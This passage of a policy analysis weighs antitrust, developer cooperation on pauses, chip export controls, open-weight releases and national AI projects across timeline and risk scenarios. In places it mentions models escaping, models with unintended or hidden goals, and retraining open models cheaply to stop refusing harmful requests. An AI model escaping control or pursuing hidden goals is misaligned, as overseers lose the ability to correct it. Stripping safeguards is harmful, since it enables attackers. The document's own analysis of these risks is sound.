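| Long timelines, misalignment | Little effect. | Little effect. | Little effect. | May backfire, unless the fund owns a broad range of shares. |
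| Long timelines, structural risk | Helps, but needs new rules if unemployment stays high for good. | Helps if new kinds of work appear, and may do harm if they don't. | May become necessary. Wasteful until then. | Helps a good deal if it starts early and invests broadly. |

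## Antitrust and cooperation between developers

A wealth fund or a payment to displaced workers shares out AI's profits but leaves the companies that earn them as powerful as before. Antitrust law can limit that power directly, for example by blocking mergers. It also forbids rivals from making agreements that restrict competition, which may include an agreement to hold back a dangerous model. A government therefore has to decide separately whether to reduce the largest companies' market power and whether to let them cooperate on safety. For example, it could break up Google and still let the resulting companies share test results.

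### Tools against market power

Competition authorities have four main tools:

- Merger review lets them stop one company from buying another. In the United States, the parties to a large deal must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, or longer if officials ask for more documents.
- Scrutiny of partnerships covers deals that fall short of a merger. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google in Anthropic. The developers had promised to spend much of the money on their investors' own cloud services.
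- Access duties make a dominant company deal with others on fair terms. In September 2025, for instance, a judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors.
- A break-up splits a company into several.

Merger review can take effect within months, but the other tools usually require an investigation or a lawsuit. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, and the court ordered Google to share data almost five years later. An AI case that began in January 2027 and moved at the same speed would produce a remedy in December 2031, not counting any appeal. The market may also change in the meantime. The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 and lost in November 2025, partly because the judge found that Meta now competed with TikTok.

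The main argument for using these tools is that a company controlling the best AI could decide who gets to use it and at what price. If AI did much of the economy's work, that control would also give the company political power. But the tightest bottlenecks today are in the supply chain rather than among frontier developers. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points to TSMC's near monopoly over advanced chips and ASML's over the machines that make them. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, calls competition between language models "pretty ferocious" and sees more danger in chips, power and construction, according to *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Joint projects have also drawn criticism. *AI rivals like OpenAI, Nvidia, and Oracle are collaborating to build ‘Stargate’* (Tully, 2025) reports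 a Yale expert's view that this data-centre partnership breaks antitrust law.

In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy*, Barnett (2026) objects that American, European and British regulators have been investigating AI markets before anyone can identify significant harm to competition. This objection is a good reason not to break up a company on suspicion, but a weaker reason not to block a merger, because a merger is hard to undo once the harm appears.

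### Why more developers might mean less caution

The best-known argument on the other side is a mathematical model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It works as follows:

1. Each of $n$ teams has a level of skill $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$.
2. Each team chooses how much effort $s$ to put into safety, from 0 to 1. Safety slows the team down.
3. The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first powerful AI.
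4. That AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's $s$. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
5. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival wins safely. The number $e$ measures "enmity". When $e$ is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If each team knows its own skill but not its rivals', then in equilibrium it chooses

$$s = \frac{c}{1 + (n-1)e}$$

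up to a maximum of 1. With $e = 1$, a team in a two-way race sets its safety effort at half its skill, and a team in a five-way race at a fifth. The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from the model's equations when $\mu$ is 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 60% | 20% |
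| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 45% |

In this example, extra teams and more information both make the race more dangerous. When teams know everyone's skill, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by $e$ and still win. With $e = 1$, the chance of disaster is 90% if the lead is 0.1 and zero if the lead is 1 or more. Learning about rivals can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the size of the lead.

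Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied these opposing effects in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model the best performer doesn't always win, and a race is more "decisive" the more a small lead improves the chance of winning. They found that public information about capabilities raises the expected risk in moderately decisive races and lowers it in highly decisive ones. Nobody knows which kind of race AI is, and this uncertainty adds to the case for keeping detailed figures on automated research confidential.

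The effect of extra teams also depends on the model's assumptions. If enmity is only 0.1, $\mu$ is 1 and teams know only their own skill, a third team slightly lowers the risk, from 39.4% to 37.5%. This is because the best of three teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two, and so can be more careful. The model also assumes that the first AI determines the outcome and that safety always reduces speed. A developer whose safety research also made its models more useful would have less reason to cut that research.

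Timelines also matter. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers who skip safety precautions move faster and avoid their cost, but risk a setback to themselves. If the prize can be won soon, those who ignore safety tend to win, but regulation helps only under some conditions. If winning takes much longer, society would do better under some conditions to encourage risk-taking.

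Experimental evidence is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early habits all contributed to unsafe choices. The experiment supports the idea that rivalry reduces caution, but it can't show whether five rivals are worse than two because it held the competitive structure constant.

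A simpler worry is that having more developers makes it more likely that one of them will be reckless. If each has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 14% with three developers and 40% with ten. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 projects aimed at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But most of these projects are far from the frontier, and breaking up Google would not make them more careful.

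### When competition improves safety

Competition can also make products safer. After a 2006 reform let English patients choose their hospital, death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition, according to *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013). Prices were fixed, so hospitals had to compete on quality. But *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that garages testing car emissions in New York State passed more cars when they had more competitors, because drivers preferred a lenient test.

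The most likely explanation for the difference is who suffers from poor quality. A bad hospital harms its own patients, while a car's exhaust harms the driver's neighbours. AI can harm both customers and outsiders. Customers will leave a developer whose agent deletes their files, so competition should reduce everyday misbehaviour. They have much less reason to leave one whose unreleased model might escape, or whose product helps a stranger make a weapon. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports a more hopeful view of competition from Europe's top antitrust enforcer, who also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. Strict liability for harm to outsiders would strengthen the case for that view, because careless companies would then pay for damage that their customers never notice.

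### What rivals may already agree on

American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. They condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. EU law bans agreements that restrict competition, except those that improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place.

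| Agreement | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test results and incident reports | Usually lawful if companies keep prices and commercial plans out of it | Usually lawful on the same condition |
| Common safety standards | Usually lawful if companies don't use them to shut out rivals | Usually lawful if the process is open and the standard is voluntary and available on fair terms |
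| Jointly delaying a model | Looks like an output limit, which courts may condemn automatically | Looks like a serious restriction, and companies would have to prove that the exception applies |

Safety is a weak defence in American courts for an agreement between developers to delay their work. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks that judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to outsiders, but that few company lawyers would want to test this. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve the agreement.

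The legal risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. A signed pact is clearly an agreement that could be prosecuted, which is not the case if each company decides for itself to stop when a model fails a test. Companies could also contract separately with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a pact, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Commitments, verification and penalties would make a pause more effective, but they would also help to prove that an unlawful agreement existed. Even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and start assisting it, could create antitrust risk if the two companies arranged this together.

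Cooperation can also make products worse. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Frontier developers could misuse a common safety standard in the same way, by agreeing to do no more than it requires.

### The exemptions proposed in 2026

In December 2024 the US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They began seeking public comment on new ones on 23 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). Companies can ask the agencies for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months. An older law protects registered research ventures from being automatically ruled illegal and from triple damages, but it excludes agreements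 that restrict output.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the uncertainty is already doing harm. Its main example is Chinese developers' campaigns to distill American models. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, testified that because of antitrust concerns, its members had been cautious in discussing how to identify these campaigns and had not discussed how to counter them. He also said that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. A company that limits access to a new model gains little if Chinese developers can distill a rival's equally capable one.

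The article supports the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that follows a 2015 law letting companies share information about cyber threats. The bill would protect information sharing about six kinds of AI risk, including weapons, theft by hostile states, loss of human oversight and dangerous self-improvement. It would also let companies jointly delay the training or release of models if they first notified the Justice Department. In court, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce those risks. The department could still seek to stop an agreement by showing that it was likely to increase the risks.

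The article was written by people who helped develop the proposal, and it understates the risk of abuse. The bill doesn't limit how long a delay may last or make companies wait for approval, and the notice stays secret. Its explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing up markets applies to information sharing but not to joint delays. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), required notice to the FTC as well, and denied protection if either agency determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive. The stricter test might have deterred collusion better, but it also gave officials more discretion over whom to prosecute. That discretion is a concern because the FTC, like the Justice Department, is now beholden to the White House, as Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*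 puts it.

Senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The politics of exemptions became harder in September, when Amodei and others called for pacing. On 21 September, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Developers also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

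Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) prefer official guidance to an exemption. Guidance is easier to correct, and one contributor recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Guidance is probably enough for shared tests and incident reports, but it would do less for joint delays because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states.

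A law requiring every developer to wait, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period, would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary pact, which makes it better than an exemption if Congress can pass it in time. An article in ProMarket's *Artificial Intelligence* section argues that individual states may be able to help too. Under existing doctrine, federal antitrust law does not apply to private conduct that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises.

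### When each policy turns harmful

Cooperation between developers helps most against misuse while only a few companies have models with dangerous abilities. Those companies can compare suspicious accounts and give defenders a new model before anyone else gets it. Cooperation helps less once open models have the same abilities, and it would do harm if the companies used security as an excuse to deny smaller rivals what they need. Breaking up developers would give thieves more targets, but a single dominant model would expose everyone to the same flaw.

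The conflict is sharpest over misalignment. If careful companies can delay together, none of them has to fall behind the others. But like a national slowdown, a joint delay becomes dangerous once it outlasts their lead over less careful developers. A lead of four to six months leaves room for a three-month delay but probably not a nine-month one. A break-up is most dangerous if it takes effect just before transformative AI arrives, while the new companies are still competing for position. If the break-up followed the search case's timetable, that would mean AI arriving in about 2032. If AI arrived in 2028, the case would still be in court.

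Both judgements reverse if the main danger is structural risk. Limiting market power does the most good over ten or twenty years, because courts have time to act and new companies have time to grow. A permanent exemption that let companies agree on delays would do the most harm over the same period, because a few companies could decide together how fast everyone else may advance. The Senate bill reduces this danger slightly by leaving lost jobs and economic disruption off its list of risks. An exemption that expired after two years, covered delays of at most 90 days and required companies to publish a summary would keep much of the benefit in an emergency.

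### Remedies that don't add developers

Some remedies limit power without creating another frontier developer. A regulator could stop cloud companies from demanding exclusive deals, make chip suppliers treat buyers equally, or let customers move their data and agents from one model to another. Blocking a merger also keeps the number of developers the same, but it might prevent a careful company from taking over a careless one.

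These remedies avoid only part of the conflict, because equal access to chips helps newcomers reach the frontier, and customers who can switch overnight put more pressure on companies to release quickly. By contrast, a duty to license a leading model on fair terms would make losing the race less damaging. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, that means lower enmity, and with five teams, halving enmity cuts the risk of disaster from 67% to about 45%. The size of that effect depends on invented inputs, and the duty would work only if companies believed that a winner with very powerful AI would still obey the law. It would also need an exception for models too dangerous to share. Still, reducing the prize for winning seems a safer way to limit power than adding competitors.

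### Verdict for the six cases

Reducing market power helps mostly if advanced AI comes late, and the parts worth using now are merger review and limits on exclusive deals. Guidance that protects shared testing and incident reports is worth having in almost any scenario. An antitrust exemption that lets developers agree to joint delays is suited to advanced AI coming soon, and it should expire unless legislators renew it.

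| | Reducing market power | Letting rivals cooperate on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, misuse | Little effect, because most cases would end too late. | Helps a good deal if companies share signs of abuse and give defenders new models first. |
| Short timelines, misalignment | Little effect at best. Backfires if it adds developers in the critical years. | Helps a good deal if nearly all frontier developers join and the delay is shorter than their lead over outsiders. |
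| Short timelines, structural risk | Helps a little through merger review. A break-up would come too late. | May backfire by letting a few companies set the pace in private. |
| Long timelines, misuse | Mixed. More developers give thieves more targets, but fewer users share the same flaw. | Helps less over time, as dangerous abilities spread to companies outside the agreement. |
| Long timelines, misalignment | Does harm if it adds careless developers. May help if it makes losing the race less costly. | Helps through shared tests and incident reports. Laws should replace private agreements to delay. |
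| Long timelines, structural risk | Helps a good deal, since courts have time to act. | Shared testing does little harm. A permanent exemption for delays backfires by protecting incumbents. |

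## Chip export controls, open-weight models and national AI projects

A careful AI developer can hold back a dangerous model only while it stays ahead of less careful ones. Export controls are the United States' main tool for extending its lead over China, and their value depends on how long that lead has to last. The value of limiting open-weight models or starting a national AI project depends just as heavily on how the future turns out, because nobody can take back a model once its weights are published, and a government rarely gives up a monopoly.

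### How chip controls slow a rival

A country's AI compute depends on how many chips it has and how much work each one does. American export controls target both by restricting sales to China of the best Nvidia chips, the lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies a chip with data fast enough to keep it running.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are also weaker, Nvidia's output would have 26 times as much computing power, equal to 23 million Nvidia H100s compared with about 880,000 for Huawei.

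The gap might be wider if the controls had let less hardware through. Huawei bought about $500 million of advanced silicon wafers from Taiwan's TSMC through a shell company, and Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before a ban took effect. Officials also set some thresholds badly. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that they underestimated how far developers could get by combining many weaker chips. They also limited the speed of connections between chips, but a manufacturer could evade that limit by understating the speed.

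Companies that can't buy chips can also rent them, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance". A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts much of this access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese-owned companies, wherever the data centre is. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the rate of useful work assumed earlier for an H100, that many chips would need about ten years for a training run of $10^{26}$ operations. Data centres already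 above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

Chinese developers already seem to be under pressure. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Another developer, Z.AI, has missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. The new rule could delay that model further, but it can't explain the whole delay.

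If transformative AI arrives in 2028, any months that chip export controls add to the American lead could matter a great deal. American developers would have more time for testing or a joint pause, though they could also use the longer lead to go faster. Chinese developers who fell behind might cut back on safety to catch up.

### Selling chips and renting them

While the United States was preparing to restrict the renting of chips, it loosened the rules on sales. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began to review applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

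This is an odd combination for a government that doesn't know when advanced AI will arrive. A cloud company can cut off a customer in an afternoon, but nobody can recall a chip that is already in China. Supervised renting would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and let the United States cut off their access in an emergency. However, a customer can hide behind a shell company and keep any model it has trained. Those weaknesses matter most if the emergency is only a year or two away. Over a longer period, renting out compute seems better than selling the chips.

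### Could China catch up by 2035?

Ord worries that the controls will have given China thirteen years of practice by 2035. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he recalls that the White House considered this danger while drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. He adds that China may have invaded Taiwan by then, in which case the West would lose its biggest source of chips.

The controls could help Huawei by sending it customers who would rather buy from Nvidia. Their money pays for new factories, and their engineers find and fix faults in Huawei's software. For example, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips on 1 December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Chu (2026) writes in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, published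 in China's state-run Global Times, that developers had for years tuned such code mainly for Nvidia's chips. Other developers can now copy DeepSeek's solutions for Huawei's chips.

But running a finished model is easier than training a new one. Epoch AI notes that when DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers on hand, and it went back to Nvidia. The December release therefore doesn't show that China can train models without American chips, although every Ascend chip that serves customers may free an Nvidia chip for research.

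Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the remaining gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's power and number of chips from the cooling units visible in satellite images and the heat they could remove. It puts the capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. At that size, the site is probably one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger's capacity will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

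A gap that size doesn't stop China from training a powerful model. On paper, 81,000 H100s could do $10^{26}$ operations in about five weeks, though Huawei's weaker software would slow the run. The controls mostly limit how many large experiments Chinese developers can run and how many customers they can serve.

Parity by 2035 looks possible but unlikely. If Nvidia doubled its output every year, Huawei would have to increase its own about 2.9-fold a year to close a 26-fold gap in nine years. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia might make in 2028. After that, forecasts are much less certain. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, which would let it fit more computing into a chip without the most advanced lithography, and it can still import many of the tools for this. A contributor to *Serving LLM on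 Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 online discussion, gave China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 if China masters the most advanced lithography and American data centres run short of electricity. Electricity is already a Chinese strength, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026).

The controls could backfire well before China catches up. Once China makes enough chips for its own needs, the United States can no longer slow it down by cutting off supply, or offer chips in return for a treaty. China would also have less to lose from a war over Taiwan if it didn't depend on the island's chip factories.

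It is harder to say how much of this the controls would have caused. China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the American controls, so it would probably have become more self-sufficient anyway. The effect also depends on the type of control. Restrictions on lithography and memory hold Huawei back directly, while restrictions on finished chips send it customers. But Huawei can't currently meet demand in China, and has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad as a result, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. A ban on Nvidia's chips therefore does little for Huawei's sales today. It will do more once Huawei has enough memory to meet demand, so that would be a sensible time to review the ban. The controls on machines could continue after that.

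### Why an open release is permanent

The developer of a closed model can ban an abusive customer, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its model's parameters gives up these options, because anyone can keep a copy and run it privately.

Users can also retrain an open model to stop refusing harmful requests. Suppose a model uses 32 billion parameters for each token and someone retrains it on 10 million tokens of examples. By the formula used earlier for training compute, this takes $6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^7$, or about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which a single H100 could do in 80 minutes. A large model needs many chips to hold it in memory, but retraining it this way still takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it originally. An open model's refusals therefore offer little protection against a determined attacker.

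The best open models now come from China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, describe Z.AI's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the latest in a run of striking releases. The best closed models are American, so the American lead over China is a rough guide to how far open models trail closed ones. The head of the Frontier Model Forum put that lead at four to six months. Parekh says it is growing to nine months, from a range of three to six, but that is a commentator's figure, not a measurement. Open models are further behind the unreleased models that American companies use internally.

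The lag also depends on how well closed developers protect their models. An American official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models to build Kimi K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). If the official is right, stricter enforcement could lengthen the lag without any rule on open release.

Open models also have many benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can study a model's inner workings, or train it to have a hidden goal and test whether evaluators find that goal. Volunteer software maintainers can use one to look for flaws in their code. Above all, open models limit the power of the leading companies and their governments, which can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open release largely for these reasons.

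### Banning, delaying or testing open models

A US ban on open-weight models would stop only American releases. The attackers of autumn 2026 could have kept using Chinese models, while American hospitals and researchers would have lost a domestic alternative to those models. The ban would work only if China joined it. Even then, it would become less effective every year as dangerous models became cheap enough for many more groups to train.

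Delaying the release of open models is more promising against misuse. For instance, a rule might require a developer to wait to release an open model until defenders have had nine months' access to a closed model with the same dangerous ability. Banks and software maintainers could use the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers got the open one. The delay would help little if maintainers couldn't clear their backlog of unpatched flaws in that time. Foreign developers could ignore the rule, as they could a ban.

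Testing before release is the least burdensome option, but an open-weight model needs a more demanding test than a closed one. Evaluators should remove its refusals and retrain it for the dangerous task, as an attacker would. Releasing the weights also can't be undone, so an inconclusive result is a stronger reason to wait than it would be for a closed model.

How long to test depends on how dangerous the model is likely to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open model brings one point of benefit a month for two years, but has a probability $p$ of enabling an attack that costs 100 points. Releasing it at once is worth $24 - 100p$. Suppose also that six months of tests would catch 70% of dangerous models and never flag a safe one. Testing first is then worth

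$$18(1-p) + 0.3p(18-100) = 18 - 42.6p$$

which is better only if $p$ is above about 10%. If equally good tests took two weeks, they would be worthwhile above about 1%. This favours a quick screening test for every highly capable open model, and a delay of months only for those that show a dangerous ability. Governments can't require the test of a Chinese developer, but their own evaluators could examine a foreign model on the day of its release and warn defenders about it.

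The risk of misalignment gives reasons both for and against releasing model weights. Nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to have unintended goals, and some users will give it access to tools without monitoring it. But independent researchers need capable models to study, and they can use closed ones only on the companies' terms. If transformative AI is ten years away, what they learn from open models may be worth more than the protection gained by delaying release for a long time, but if it is one year away, they have much less time to learn anything.

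### What a national project might gain

A government could run a national AI project in several ways. It might only buy computers for university researchers, a program that would be easy to stop. It might direct private developers through contracts. In the most extreme case, it could take over frontier development and forbid private work above some level of capability.

The case for the extreme version is strongest if timelines are short and the risk of misalignment is high. Soldiers could guard the data centres and officials could vet the staff, which would make it harder for China to steal a model. A single project would also end the race between American companies. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, having fewer hostile teams lowers the chance of disaster. A government that controlled all frontier development in its country could also pause it without worrying about domestic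 rivals or antitrust law.

The usual precedent for a national AI project is the Manhattan Project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put its cost at 0.4% of American national output. The same share today would be about $125 billion. The largest technology companies together already spend more than that on data centres each year, so a government would add authority and security rather than money.

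The Manhattan Project is a less encouraging precedent for security and pausing. Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb despite the secrecy. The project began out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, but it continued after Allied intelligence found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but almost all his colleagues stayed. A national AI project might be just as hard to stop after the original reason for it had gone.

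The greatest danger of a national AI project is that someone uses it to seize power. Leaders who want to override a constitution normally need soldiers and officials to obey them, but a leader with sole control of AI that could do those people's work might not need their obedience. Separate companies offer some protection because none of them controls all the capable systems, and the courts and the government can restrain each one. Journalists, outside evaluators and whistleblowers would also see less of a secret national project, and the government would be judging the safety of its own work.

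A project like this would be difficult to undo. Its staff, chips and methods would be in one organisation, and agencies would depend on it. Rivals would by then have responded with their own projects, which is why the map of three strategies treats a state-led race as the choice that leaves the fewest ways to change course. Governments could get much of the security benefit while leaving the companies separate, by setting strict standards for protecting private data centres and helping to cover the cost of meeting them.

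### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (the founder of Scale AI) argue that rival states would try to sabotage a national AI project as well as race against it. They reason that if a state rushing towards superintelligence loses control of its AI, everyone suffers, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. A threatened state could respond by secretly spoiling training runs, launching cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bombing data centres.

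Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the AI superpowers' position, and that fear of sabotage could deter any state from seeking dominance. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to make clear how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and let others see more of what happens inside those centres.

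A simple inequality shows what the argument depends on. Let $q$ be the rival's estimate of the chance that the project will lead to domination, $L$ its loss in that case, $s$ the chance that sabotage prevents it, $r$ the chance that sabotage starts a war, and $W$ the loss from the war. Sabotage is worthwhile for the rival if

$$sqL > rW$$

The rival should attempt sabotage once $q$ passes 20% if domination and war would be equally bad, half of sabotage attempts succeed, and one in ten leads to war.

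Critics doubt that a state could estimate these quantities well enough for deterrence to work. Much of the progress in AI happens in software, which satellites cannot detect. Even Anthropic warned its investors that it might notice an acceleration in its own research only after it had happened, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the company. Sabotage may also fail, because a developer can keep backup copies of its models and spread its training over many sites.

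The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because mutual assured destruction rests on a threat to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under this arrangement, a state would have to strike first, possibly at a nuclear power, over a project that might have failed anyway. That threat is hard to believe until the project is close to success, and by then a false alarm could start a war. If advanced AI comes late, the arrangement would have to survive many such moments while training runs became cheaper and easier to hide.

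The argument is fairly convincing as a warning, though. China has far less compute than the United States, so it may have more to gain from sabotaging a US national project than from racing it. Export controls that kept China behind would strengthen that incentive. If the critics are right that deterrence would fail, a national project is no safer, because little would restrain the race. The proposals for clearer communication and more visible data centres are useful whoever is right, because a treaty to slow AI would need them too.

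### Verdict for the six cases

The value of chip controls depends on how soon transformative AI arrives. They are worth keeping while it might arrive within a few years, with regular reviews of the ban on finished chips. Quick tests of highly capable open models are worth requiring in most of the six cases, but a national ban on such models is a poor choice in all of them. A full national project is plausibly justified only if timelines are short and misalignment is the main danger, and even then it could go badly wrong.

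| | Chip export controls | Testing open models, and delaying dangerous ones | Full national AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, misuse | Help a little by slowing the Chinese open models that attackers would use next. | Helps if defenders use the time, though foreign releases escape the rule. | Helps a little by making models harder to steal. |
| Short timelines, misalignment | Help a good deal if American developers spend the longer lead on safety. Otherwise they may just add to the race. | Helps a little by keeping some models recallable, at a cost to outside researchers. | May help by ending the domestic race. Backfires if it provokes a faster foreign one or sabotage. |
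| Short timelines, structural risk | Mixed. They preserve the American lead but give China more reason to escalate. | Does slight harm if delays strengthen the leading companies. | Backfires by putting the most powerful systems under a few people's control. |
| Long timelines, misuse | Little effect, as dangerous models need fewer chips each year. | Helps less over time, as more groups can train such models themselves. | Little effect. |
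| Long timelines, misalignment | May backfire if China no longer needs foreign chips and the United States has nothing to bargain with. | Quick tests help. Long delays would hold back safety research. | Probably does harm by hiding mistakes and committing the country to one approach. |
| Long timelines, structural risk | Probably backfire by speeding up a rival chip industry and deepening hostility. | Quick tests do little harm. Long delays protect incumbents. | Backfires badly if the monopoly becomes permanent. |
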